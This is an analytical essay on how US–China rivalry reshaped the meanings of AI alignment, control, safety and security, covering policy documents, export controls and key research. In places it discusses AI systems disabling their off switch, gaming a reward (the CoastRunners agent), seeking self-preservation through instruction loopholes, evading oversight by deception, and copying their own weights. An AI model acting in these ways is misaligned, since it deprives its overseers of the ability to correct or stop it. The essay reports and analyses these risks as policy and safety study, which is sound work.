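# How US–China rivalry changed the meaning of AI alignment, control, safety and security

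## What alignment, control, safety and security meant in AI research

Researchers, companies and governments use the words alignment, control, safety and security to discuss how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from doing harm. By 2023, AI researchers had given each word a working sense concerned with how AI systems behave or how people attack or abuse them. Over the next two years, as the United States and China came to treat AI as a contest between them, American national-security writers gave the words other meanings. Alignment came to mean agreement with democratic values, control came to mean denying AI to an adversary, and safety came to mean dependability in war. "AI security" came to cover much of what safety had covered before. The technical senses remain in use, so an engineer and an official can now agree on a sentence but mean different things by it.

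### Alignment

The AI researcher Paul Christiano deliberately defined alignment narrowly. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with an operator, H, when the AI is trying to do what H wants it to do. Suppose an AI buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts this AI as aligned because it was trying to do what she wanted. Knowing her preference would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He admitted that the definition is very imprecise, because it is unclear what a "motive" is in a machine-learning system, and "what H wants" is even harder to define. His usual example of misalignment, which he gave in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), is a system that works to fill the future with paperclips while people want humanity to flourish.

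Milder failures have already happened. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) recounts how researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The agent learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race.

In Christiano's definition, H can be anyone, so a system that tries to do what a censor, a fraudster or a general in either army wants is aligned with that person. Gabriel therefore divides alignment into two parts. The technical part is how to build values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them. The normative part is which values to build in and who has the right to choose them. Even with a single user, the system could follow her literal instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have on reflection, her interests, or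 moral values. Literal instructions can differ from what the user wants, as they did when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

Gabriel doubts that engineers could finish the technical part first and then load whichever values they like. Much of modern AI rests on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by maximising a numerical reward. That method suits moral theories that add up good outcomes better than theories built on rights. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) adds a practical reason: data for one target may be more expensive or less reliable than data for another, which affects the choice of method. Still, the usual description of alignment combines the technical work with the choice of values. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), people commonly describe the problem as making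 AI act on human "intentions or values". That paper recasts it in the terms economists use for a principal and an agent who acts on the principal's behalf, so it becomes natural to ask who an aligned system's principal is.

"Alignment with democratic values" is one possible answer to Gabriel's normative question, and it may be a good one. But solving the technical part would not show that it is better than any other answer, since a method that makes a system faithful to one principal could in principle make it faithful to that principal's enemy.

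### Control

In a 1951 radio address, Alan Turing imagined people keeping clever machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed when a machine would have reason to let people switch it off.

Their game has a robot, a person and a switch. The robot has an action in mind but does not know what the action is worth to the person. It can act at once and bypass her. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can announce its plan and wait, leaving her free to press the switch. Write U for the worth of the action to her, and π for the probability, given U, that she lets the robot go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

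Δ = E[π·U] − max(E[U], 0),

that is, the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. Say the robot gives the plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 2 on average. A person who always judges correctly will let the good plan through and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 and Δ is 4. If she decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot does better to disable the switch.

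Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ, the robot's incentive to let a person switch it off, is never negative when the person is rational, and is positive whenever the robot thinks its plan could turn out either good or bad for her. If the robot is certain of her preferences, any chance that she will err gives it a reason to bypass her. Sometimes it should, as in their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

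Control in this sense means that people can oversee, correct and stop a machine, even if it does not share their goals. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) still treats the ability to switch a system off as central to control. This definition is the same whether the people are American or Chinese.

Researchers did not always distinguish control from alignment. Christiano first wrote of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and changed his wording after some people objected to the phrase. He also saw a slight difference between the terms. The control problem was how to cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, for example by locking it in a secure box. Alignment was the attempt to avoid such differences in preferences altogether. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and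 Artificial* (2022) treats a loss of control as a kind of misalignment, because people value staying in control.

### Safety

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used "safety" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to mean preventing accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. For example, an office cleaning robot rewarded only for speed may knock over a vase in its way, and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision. They listed security, privacy, fairness and military uses as separate concerns, and thought researchers could discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligent machines.

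Engineers had spoken of safety long before that. In aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry, system safety means keeping accidental failures of a whole installation rare and tolerable. Its practitioners look for hazards and estimate how often each will occur. Amodei and colleagues cite one of the field's successes, a formal proof that the US federal aircraft collision-avoidance system behaves correctly, but add that such proofs are often infeasible for machine learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains that software safety engineering relies on a control structure that people wrote line by line, whereas a machine-learning system learns its own. That structure is stored in weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and nobody can readily interpret them.

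The engineering sense of safety also applies whatever a system is for. A missile battery that never fires by accident is safe in the same way as an X-ray machine that never overdoses a patient. Someone who applies this sense to military AI is using an old and respectable meaning of the word, though calling a system safe in this sense reveals little about whose goals it serves.

Among AI researchers, the meaning of "safety" has mostly broadened. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) included making systems withstand hazards, monitoring them, aligning them, and reducing the dangers of the setting where people deploy them. Other researchers include biased decisions or offensive content. In February 2025, the experts in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* agreed that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacks and data breaches,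 but they did not agree on what safety means. For some it meant that a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others also included ethical concerns.

### Security, and the place of misuse

In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish safety from security by whether someone intends the harm. For example, when Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may garble, she can attach a checksum as a safety measure. This is a short number computed from the text, which Bob computes again at his end. The checksum doesn't stop Eve, who alters the message and recomputes the checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a security measure, such as a code that depends on a secret key. In AI, security problems include criminals trying to fool face-recognition systems and spies stealing a model's weights. A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic and still be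 vulnerable to hackers.

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) also distinguish the two by the direction of the harm. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, while security protects the system from attackers. They explain that the two fields think differently because an attacker may trigger on every run a fault that chance would trigger once in a million. Estimates from past failures are therefore of little use against attackers, so security engineers plan for the worst case.

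Classifying a harm by intent usually gives the same result as classifying it by direction, but misuse is an exception. If a man gets a chatbot to help him build a bomb, the harm runs from the system to the outside world, which makes it a safety problem, but a hostile person causes it, which makes it a security problem. If he first has to break the chatbot's safeguards, he has also attacked the system. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used "security" for attacks on a machine-learning system and "abuse" for attacks that use one. But the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use under safety, as Lin and colleagues point out.

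This confusion has practical consequences. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover security. The officials who write the rules leave security out because they come from fields that treat the two separately, as nuclear negotiators do. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, as the Center for AI Policy notes in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). Some dangers are neither accidents nor misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that AI might destabilize nuclear deterrence. Two states could then frighten each other into a war even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused one.

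### How a subject becomes a matter of national security

"Security" also has a history in the study of international relations. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of securitization, the process by which a subject comes to count as a matter of security. A securitizing actor, such as a minister, claims that something threatens the survival of a referent object, which is most often a nation but can be anything from individuals to humanity. If an audience accepts the claim, the actor gains licence to take exceptional measures, such as secrecy, that ordinary politics would not allow. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) stress that the audience's acceptance proves only that the actor was persuasive, whether or not the danger is real.

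The theory is weakest on the role of the audience. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde held that nothing becomes a security issue until the audience accepts it as one, but critics quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited* complain that they gave only vague signs for recognising acceptance. There may also be several audiences. In 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win public support for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament, which was the approval he needed. A speech calling Chinese AI systems a mortal danger is therefore, by itself, an attempt at securitization. Whether it succeeded depends on what legislatures, agencies and the public did next, and scholars disagree about how much policy has to change for it to count as a success.

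Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish threat-based from risk-based framing and found both in American government texts. A threat-based text typically names an adversary and describes direct harm to the survival of what is being protected, and so argues for urgent and exceptional steps. An example is "China will use AI to overpower us." A risk-based text describes conditions that could lead to harm, often without an enemy, and argues for precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. An example is "a poorly tested model could bring down a power grid." Both differ from normal politics, in which people weigh AI's harms against its benefits as they would with any other industry.

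The referent object can also be larger than a nation. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009), Buzan and Wæver called securitization above the level of states "macrosecuritization." When someone warns that AI might escape all human control, humanity is what must survive. Such claims are harder to win support for, because states easily cast one another as threats and each has a public ready to listen, while humanity has no government to act on its behalf.

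National and global framings can lead to the same policy, so the policy alone does not show which danger its makers had in mind. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells imagine a US government that requires leading AI companies to guard their model weights so that China cannot copy them. The motive is rivalry, but the same protections would also keep the weights from terrorists.

### Four questions and four kinds of change

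One can tell whether a word has changed its meaning by asking, of any sentence that uses it, what the speaker wants to protect, against what, who should do the protecting, and what would count as success. The thing to be protected is called the referent object, and the first two questions correspond to what Qi and colleagues call objectives of protection and threat models. Two speakers who give the same four answers mean the same thing by the word, even if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

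"We must keep AI under control" can mean different things when said by a machine-learning researcher and by an official who administers export controls, the rules on which goods and know-how may leave the country.

| Question | Machine-learning researcher | Export-control official |
|---|---|---|
| What to protect | The people whom the system affects, perhaps all of humanity | The nation's security and its technological lead |
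| Against what | An AI system that acts outside human direction | A rival state that acquires advanced chips, model weights or know-how |
| Who protects | Developers and operators, with tools for oversight and shutdown | The government, through licences and enforcement, and the companies that must comply |
| What counts as success | People can correct or stop the system when they need to | The rival does not get the technology |

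Efforts to keep AI technology from China can succeed while efforts to keep AI systems under human control fail, and the reverse is also true. An American system may disable its own off switch even if no restricted chips reach China. A spy may copy a system that people can always correct, and the copy will then follow the spy's instructions just as reliably.

Words change in several ways, and each requires different evidence. The plainest is replacement, as when an institute changes "safety" in its title to "security". The four answers may change with the title or stay the same. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the Center for AI Policy pointed out that the change might be in name only, and that one has to look at the work. A word can also narrow, keeping only some of its answers to "against what?", so that a "safety" that once covered accidents, misuse and bias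 now covers misuse alone. Or a word can acquire a second meaning in one community while another keeps the first, as with "control" in the table. This last change probably misleads people most, because speakers from the two communities have no reason to notice the difference.

The last kind does not appear in definitions. An office can keep the word "safety" and give the same four answers as before while moving its money and staff to something else. Detecting this requires reading budgets and staffing plans, the order in which a strategy lists its aims, and the record of what officials did when safety and speed conflicted.

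## 2023 and 2024: safety as the shared word of summits, hearings and the White House

In late 2023 the American government, its allies and China all used the word "safety" to discuss the dangers of AI. The word was broad enough to cover accidents, misuse and systems that escape human control, and a government could endorse it without saying whose values an AI system should serve. But some of the links between safety and national security that became prominent in 2025 already existed.

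### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. The first of its eight principles was that AI must be safe and secure, which meant testing systems before use and checking that they work as intended and resist misuse. The others dealt with competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and American leadership abroad.

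Civil rights therefore had a separate principle, and Biden gave discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare as examples of what it addressed. The principle still overlapped with safety, because red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, was meant to uncover discriminatory outputs as well as unforeseen behaviour and opportunities for misuse. The order's list of definitions has 33 entries, but none for "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy".

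The strictest duties fell on developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Biden gave three examples of such tasks:

- helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
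- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation"

The last of these is loss of control as researchers use the term. An American president had listed it alongside weapons of mass destruction as a security risk, and it could arise without a foreign enemy.

Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their plans to train such models, who held the weights, how the weights were protected, and what red-team tests found. Until official testing guidance existed, they also had to report the results of any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a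 capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that minimum size would take about twelve days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for the national defence. That part of the order is headed "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", so in 2023 a safety measure already depended on a defence power. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to require grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers who screen orders for dangerous sequences.

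Foreign rivals came up mostly outside the discussion of safety. Biden asked for rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. He also ordered a separate national security memorandum on adversaries' use of AI. The government was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China under other rules. On safety itself, Biden wanted to promote common principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

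### The Bletchley Declaration

Some of those competitors attended the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park two days later, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

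The Declaration's signatories named intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as the two main sources of danger. They did not use the phrase "loss of control". "Control" and "alignment" have their technical senses here, but the signatories did not specify which humans' intent they meant, whereas Christiano's definition of alignment requires a particular operator. They also mentioned neither democracy nor military use. These omissions probably made it easier for Washington and Beijing to endorse the same text.

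The British government, in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), called the result a landmark agreement that recognised a "shared consensus" on opportunities and risks. As the host, it had good reason to see the summit as a success. The countries agreed on a description of the danger but on very little about what any of them had to do. They promised to study the risks together and to build "respective" policies, which might differ according to national circumstances.

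### Witnesses and senators

In 2023 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that a powerful enough AI without safeguards might threaten humanity as a whole. He said that highly autonomous systems could be "misused or simply make catastrophic mistakes". In 2016 he and his co-authors had used "safety" only for accidents, but in his testimony he described a spectrum of problems that included both misuse and human extinction.

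Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, warned the same committee that "loss of control" could come within a few years, using a phrase that the Bletchley signatories later avoided (quoted in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). He argued that an AI whose goal includes or merely implies that it must keep operating has, in effect, a goal of self-preservation, and that a powerful system might exploit a loophole in its instructions to achieve it. Bengio concluded that waiting for failures and then fixing them could do severe harm, because people may get only a few chances to align a superhuman system.

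Both men were concerned with protecting humanity or society at large. Some politicians took up this concern without mentioning a rival. Representative Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity deserved attention, because events that unlikely do happen, as with hurricanes.

In 2024 two groups of senators wrote about what people then called AI safety, but they focused on different problems. Chuck Schumer and three colleagues treated AI as an uncertain technology. They asked the relevant committees to define artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and to estimate how likely and how dangerous it was. Mitt Romney and three others focused on hostile users, warning that "foreign adversaries, terrorists, and less sophisticated bad actors" could misuse advanced AI to threaten US national security, particularly by making weapons.

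### The US AI Safety Institute

The United States announced at the Bletchley summit that it would set up its own AI Safety Institute to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department that writes measurement and engineering standards.

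In its strategy, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, the institute wrote that countries everywhere should adopt AI safety practices "to the greatest extent possible", and proposed a network of similar institutes that would share tests and methods. China had not joined the network when Wasil and Durgin wrote. A Senate bill of the same year, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have had officials seek coalitions with "like-minded countries" on AI standards. Members would have been expected to protect their research and intellectual property as well as meet safety standards. Biden's order had referred to working with competitors, but the arrangements that followed were mostly among friendly countries.

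The administration also argued that safety work would help American industry. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden wrote that the United States had led in tests and standards as well as inventions for many earlier technologies, and that those tests and standards had allowed the world to adopt the technologies reliably. He concluded that testing AI would be essential both to its benefits and to "preserving United States AI leadership".

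This reasoning is plausible for products whose buyers fear failure, such as aircraft. It is weaker where a test delays a release and customers would have bought the model anyway. The reasoning also made safety partly a means to something else, so anyone who came to believe that testing slowed American companies would have lost one of the official reasons for testing.

### What American and Chinese experts said

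Akash Wasil and Tim Durgin compared how prominent people in the United States and China described extreme risks. They searched Chinese sources for terms such as "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated statements that had no English version. In both countries they favoured officials, senior academics and people likely to advise governments. For the United States, they looked mainly at policymakers and at testimony to official bodies.

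Wasil and Durgin found similar fears on each side. Scientists at Peking University wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. A Chinese standards committee told providers of generative AI to be cautious with models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. Biden's executive order had already named two of these abilities. It included deception in its definition of dual-use models and required companies to report test results, including those on self-replication. The clearest difference was that the Chinese committee also counted content that violates "core Socialist values" among the main security risks. Wasil and Durgin found nothing comparable in the American statements.

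The overlap is real, but the method exaggerates it. Wasil and Durgin deliberately collected statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their paper shows that influential people in both countries held these views, but not how many did. They describe their approach as subjective and not comprehensive, and they attribute worries about existential risk in China to an "influential minority" of scholars. They also left US–China competition and military AI to future work, and some of the people they quote may have spoken just as readily about winning an AI race.

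### The memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024, the White House released the national security memorandum that Biden had ordered a year earlier. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it at the National Defense University as the country's first strategy for "harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" for national security, Stars and Stripes (2024) reported. It had three aims: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and to build international rules for the technology.

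This time the White House defined its terms. "AI safety" meant the ways people and organisations reduce harm "to individuals and society" from malicious use, misapplication, failures, accidents and unintended behaviour. "AI security" meant protecting AI systems, including their training data, from attack, theft and damage. Like those of Qi and colleagues, these definitions depend on whether the harm comes from an AI system or is done to it, so misuse falls under safety.

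The memorandum also used "safety" more loosely, as the last item in a recurring list of things that agencies must protect: human rights, civil rights, civil liberties, privacy and safety. In one passage the list continues with "other democratic values". In this list, "safety" seems to mean people's physical safety, which made it a democratic principle as well as a property of a well-tested machine. Biden also wanted agencies to ensure that the government's "AI innovation aligns with democratic values". Here "aligns" referred to the government's conduct rather than a model's goals.

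The policy sections of his memorandum refer to "competitors" and "adversaries" without naming China. He wrote that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to obtain American AI, and that they had previously used research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking to get at American science. He told intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain, and the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose training techniques. He also wrote that if the United States lost its lead, safety, human rights and democratic norms would erode around the world. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, read the memorandum chiefly as proof that the administration took the danger of losing the global AI race seriously.

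Yet a large part of the policy restrained the American government. In the companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), officials prohibited national security agencies from using AI to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
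- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits
- infer people's emotions from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff
- work out someone's religion, race, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
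- make the final decision on someone's immigration status
- circulate intelligence analysis that rests solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Only the rules on casualties and nuclear weapons concern the use of force, and most of the others protect people from American agencies. For autonomous weapons, officials pointed to an existing Pentagon directive.

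Other risky uses remained legal under conditions. They included tracking people in real time by their biometrics, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and deploying malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight. An agency had to weigh benefits against risks, test the system in realistic conditions, and train its operators not to trust the output too much. But its chief AI officer could grant renewable one-year waivers of any of these requirements if compliance would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". These waivers did not apply to the nine prohibitions. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an unofficial copy of the framework, includes the waiver rules.

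### Whether safety had moved inside national security

The use of the word "safety" had partly shifted by October 2024, but its meaning had hardly changed. It still meant protecting individuals and society, and it covered accidents and bias as well as weapons. In that month's national security memorandum, the White House told the AI Safety Institute to advise developers on the risk of models being used to harass or impersonate people.

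Who did the work changed, and the government now measured success by American leadership as well as by the prevention of harm. The White House asked the institute to test at least two leading models before release for capabilities that "might pose a threat to national security", such as helping with cyberattacks or carrying out malicious acts autonomously. The institute had to report its findings every year to the president through the national security adviser. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department would run them for nuclear threats.

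One provision, however, kept the institute from judging whether AI systems were fit for the government's own national security uses. Biden left that judgment to the agencies concerned, and the institute remained a civilian body with civilian concerns. Still, a later administration could now keep the tests for weapons and cyberattack risks and drop those for discrimination without having to build much that was new.

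The memorandum is better evidence of what the Biden White House intended than of what agencies did. The deadlines for the institute's first tests and for the agencies' new safeguards fell in April 2025, three months after Biden left office. President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, according to the legal site CounselStack. The memorandum lasted until 5 June 2026, when Trump signed a directive that replaced both it and its associated guidance, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

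## Control: from human oversight of AI to keeping AI from China

While the Biden White House was writing about AI safety, the Commerce Department was cutting China off from the chips that the most capable AI systems need. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers American export controls. "Control" in this sense is an old legal term, not one borrowed from AI researchers, and a controlled item is one that a seller may need a licence to send abroad. Both meanings of the word came to be used about AI when export controls were applied to AI systems or the means of building them.

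### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The first broad restrictions came on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send China advanced computing chips, computers that contain them, or certain goods destined for supercomputers. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most applications, meaning it would normally refuse them. It also claimed authority over some chips made abroad with American software or technology.

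The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricted chipmaking equipment to keep China from making such chips itself. According to its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made processors or memory chips beyond a set level of sophistication. Applications to supply Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial, while BIS would decide those for multinationals' factories case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories make these chips.

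Earlier limits on what Americans could do had generally applied only if they knew that their work served a prohibited purpose, such as a missile programme. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, made this hard to know. BIS therefore required a licence even when nobody could tell what a chip would be for, in effect restricting who could have the technology rather than how they could use it.

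BIS gave two main reasons for the export controls. China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles and to speed up military decisions, and it was using AI to monitor its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". BIS feared AI that the Chinese government could control, and did not list loss of control over AI among its reasons.

In October 2023 BIS tightened the rules and gave a new explanation centred on AI models. It said China was developing them to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies, as quoted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn. The update also banned sales to China of the H800, a chip from the American company Nvidia that the 2022 rules had allowed, according to Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). The H20,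 which is worse for training models but better for running them, remained legal.

### The diffusion rule

Chinese companies got round these rules by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and renting computing power from data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world and, for the first time, covered model weights. BIS sorted countries into three groups, which Gibson Dunn describe as follows.

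| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted | Generally available |
| Most other countries, including Israel, Singapore and some members of NATO and the EU | Available up to a cap, with more for approved data centres | Presumption of denial, but American and allied companies could store weights there under strict security |
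| China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The caps limited friendly countries as well as rivals. An approved data-centre company from the middle group could buy more chips, but only up to a ceiling BIS set about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. American cloud companies with the broadest authorisation had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. BIS wanted the capacity to train the leading models to stay in a handful of countries.

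The limits on weights applied to closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained anywhere in the world on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, because foreign developers might not know about the claim or might not comply with it.

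BIS gave broader reasons than it had in 2022. It still cited military uses and surveillance, but also warned that AI could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and that the danger came from "both state and non-state actors". BIS proposed to deal with this misuse by deciding who could have the model.

The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that officials promised a replacement and said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and harmed diplomatic relations.

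Officials were still trying to keep AI from China. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists what BIS published the same day, including a policy statement on chips used to train AI models and advice on preventing the diversion of chips to forbidden buyers. Officials also kept applying export controls to models. Tech Brew mentions an "abrupt export control order" of June 2026 on Fable and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models.

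### Why a stolen model matters in both senses

Model weights are harder to contain than chips. A million chips may be difficult to smuggle, as Amodei points out, but anyone who has copied a model's weights can send them across the world immediately.

If a spy copies the weights of an American model, the United States has failed to control the model in the sense of denying it to a rival, and the developer cannot oversee the copy. Suppose the model refuses to help make nerve agents. Some of the developer's safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers and staff who can close an abuser's account, are outside the model and are not copied with the weights. The developer also trained the model to refuse, but the spy can try to undo this with further training. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it cannot correct the copy or switch it off, and a thief abroad can ignore an American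 court.

The thief may still keep the copy under control in the technical sense. But two operators must now each control the system, and the thief may know much less about it than the original operator.

The two senses of control overlap most when the model itself might steal its weights. A system that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would run into many of the same barriers as a spy, so good security for weights serves both kinds of control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that data centres seeking approval under the diffusion rule would have needed protections for their supply chains, staff and networks, including a demanding federal standard for cloud services. The Trump administration kept some of this concern. GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes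 its call for military and intelligence data centres able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

Security against theft can't protect weights that a developer publishes. BIS exempted open-weight models from the diffusion rule, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. A company could therefore lawfully publish weights that a spy would otherwise have to steal, and each powerful open model would exempt some closed ones. The White House made a similar exception for open-weight models in a voluntary scheme for testing models' cyber capabilities before release. According to Tech Brew, one likely reason is that the review would achieve little, because anyone can download open weights and remove the safeguards.

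A rival can also learn from a model without obtaining its weights, through distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Restrictions on moving chips or weights across borders don't stop this, because neither has to move. The original developer can try to detect and block suspicious customers, but it doesn't control the new model's safeguards. In January 2025 there were already reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled Western models. Amodei took no position on the reports in his essay, but ChinaTalk interviewed him about technical defences against distillation and espionage.

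### Amodei's case for denial

Amodei wrote the essay about a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones in some respects at a lower reported cost. He argued that export controls mattered more than ever, although R1's success under them might suggest that they had failed.

Amodei's argument begins with scaling, the tendency of models trained with more computing power to do better across a wide range of tasks, all else equal. For illustration, he supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks and a $10 million model 40%. Better methods also reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability, by a factor he guessed to be about four each year. But companies spend the savings on training more capable models, because those are so valuable. Since an efficient method lets a rival do more with each chip, Amodei does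 not consider it a reason to sell the rival more chips.

He thought DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with this trend. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $6 million. At the usual rate, training a model as good as the American leaders of a year earlier should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much as training those models had. V3 was somewhat worse than they were, perhaps by a factor of two in computing power, so about an eighth of their cost would have been normal. R1 added a second stage of training, in which a model learns to reason by trial and reward. That method was so new that small sums still bought large gains, and several companies could briefly compete on it.

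DeepSeek's chips did not show that the controls had failed, either. It reportedly had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion. Some were probably H800s shipped before the ban, some were H20s that were still legal, and any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Amodei did not believe that the controls were meant to stop a few tens of thousands of chips. He argued that a country can hide $1 billion of trade but can hardly hide $100 billion.

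That difference in scale mattered because Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have that many chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead. If China did not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. Amodei concluded that only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips from China. He wanted to prevent an authoritarian state from gaining military dominance, not to deny Chinese people the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

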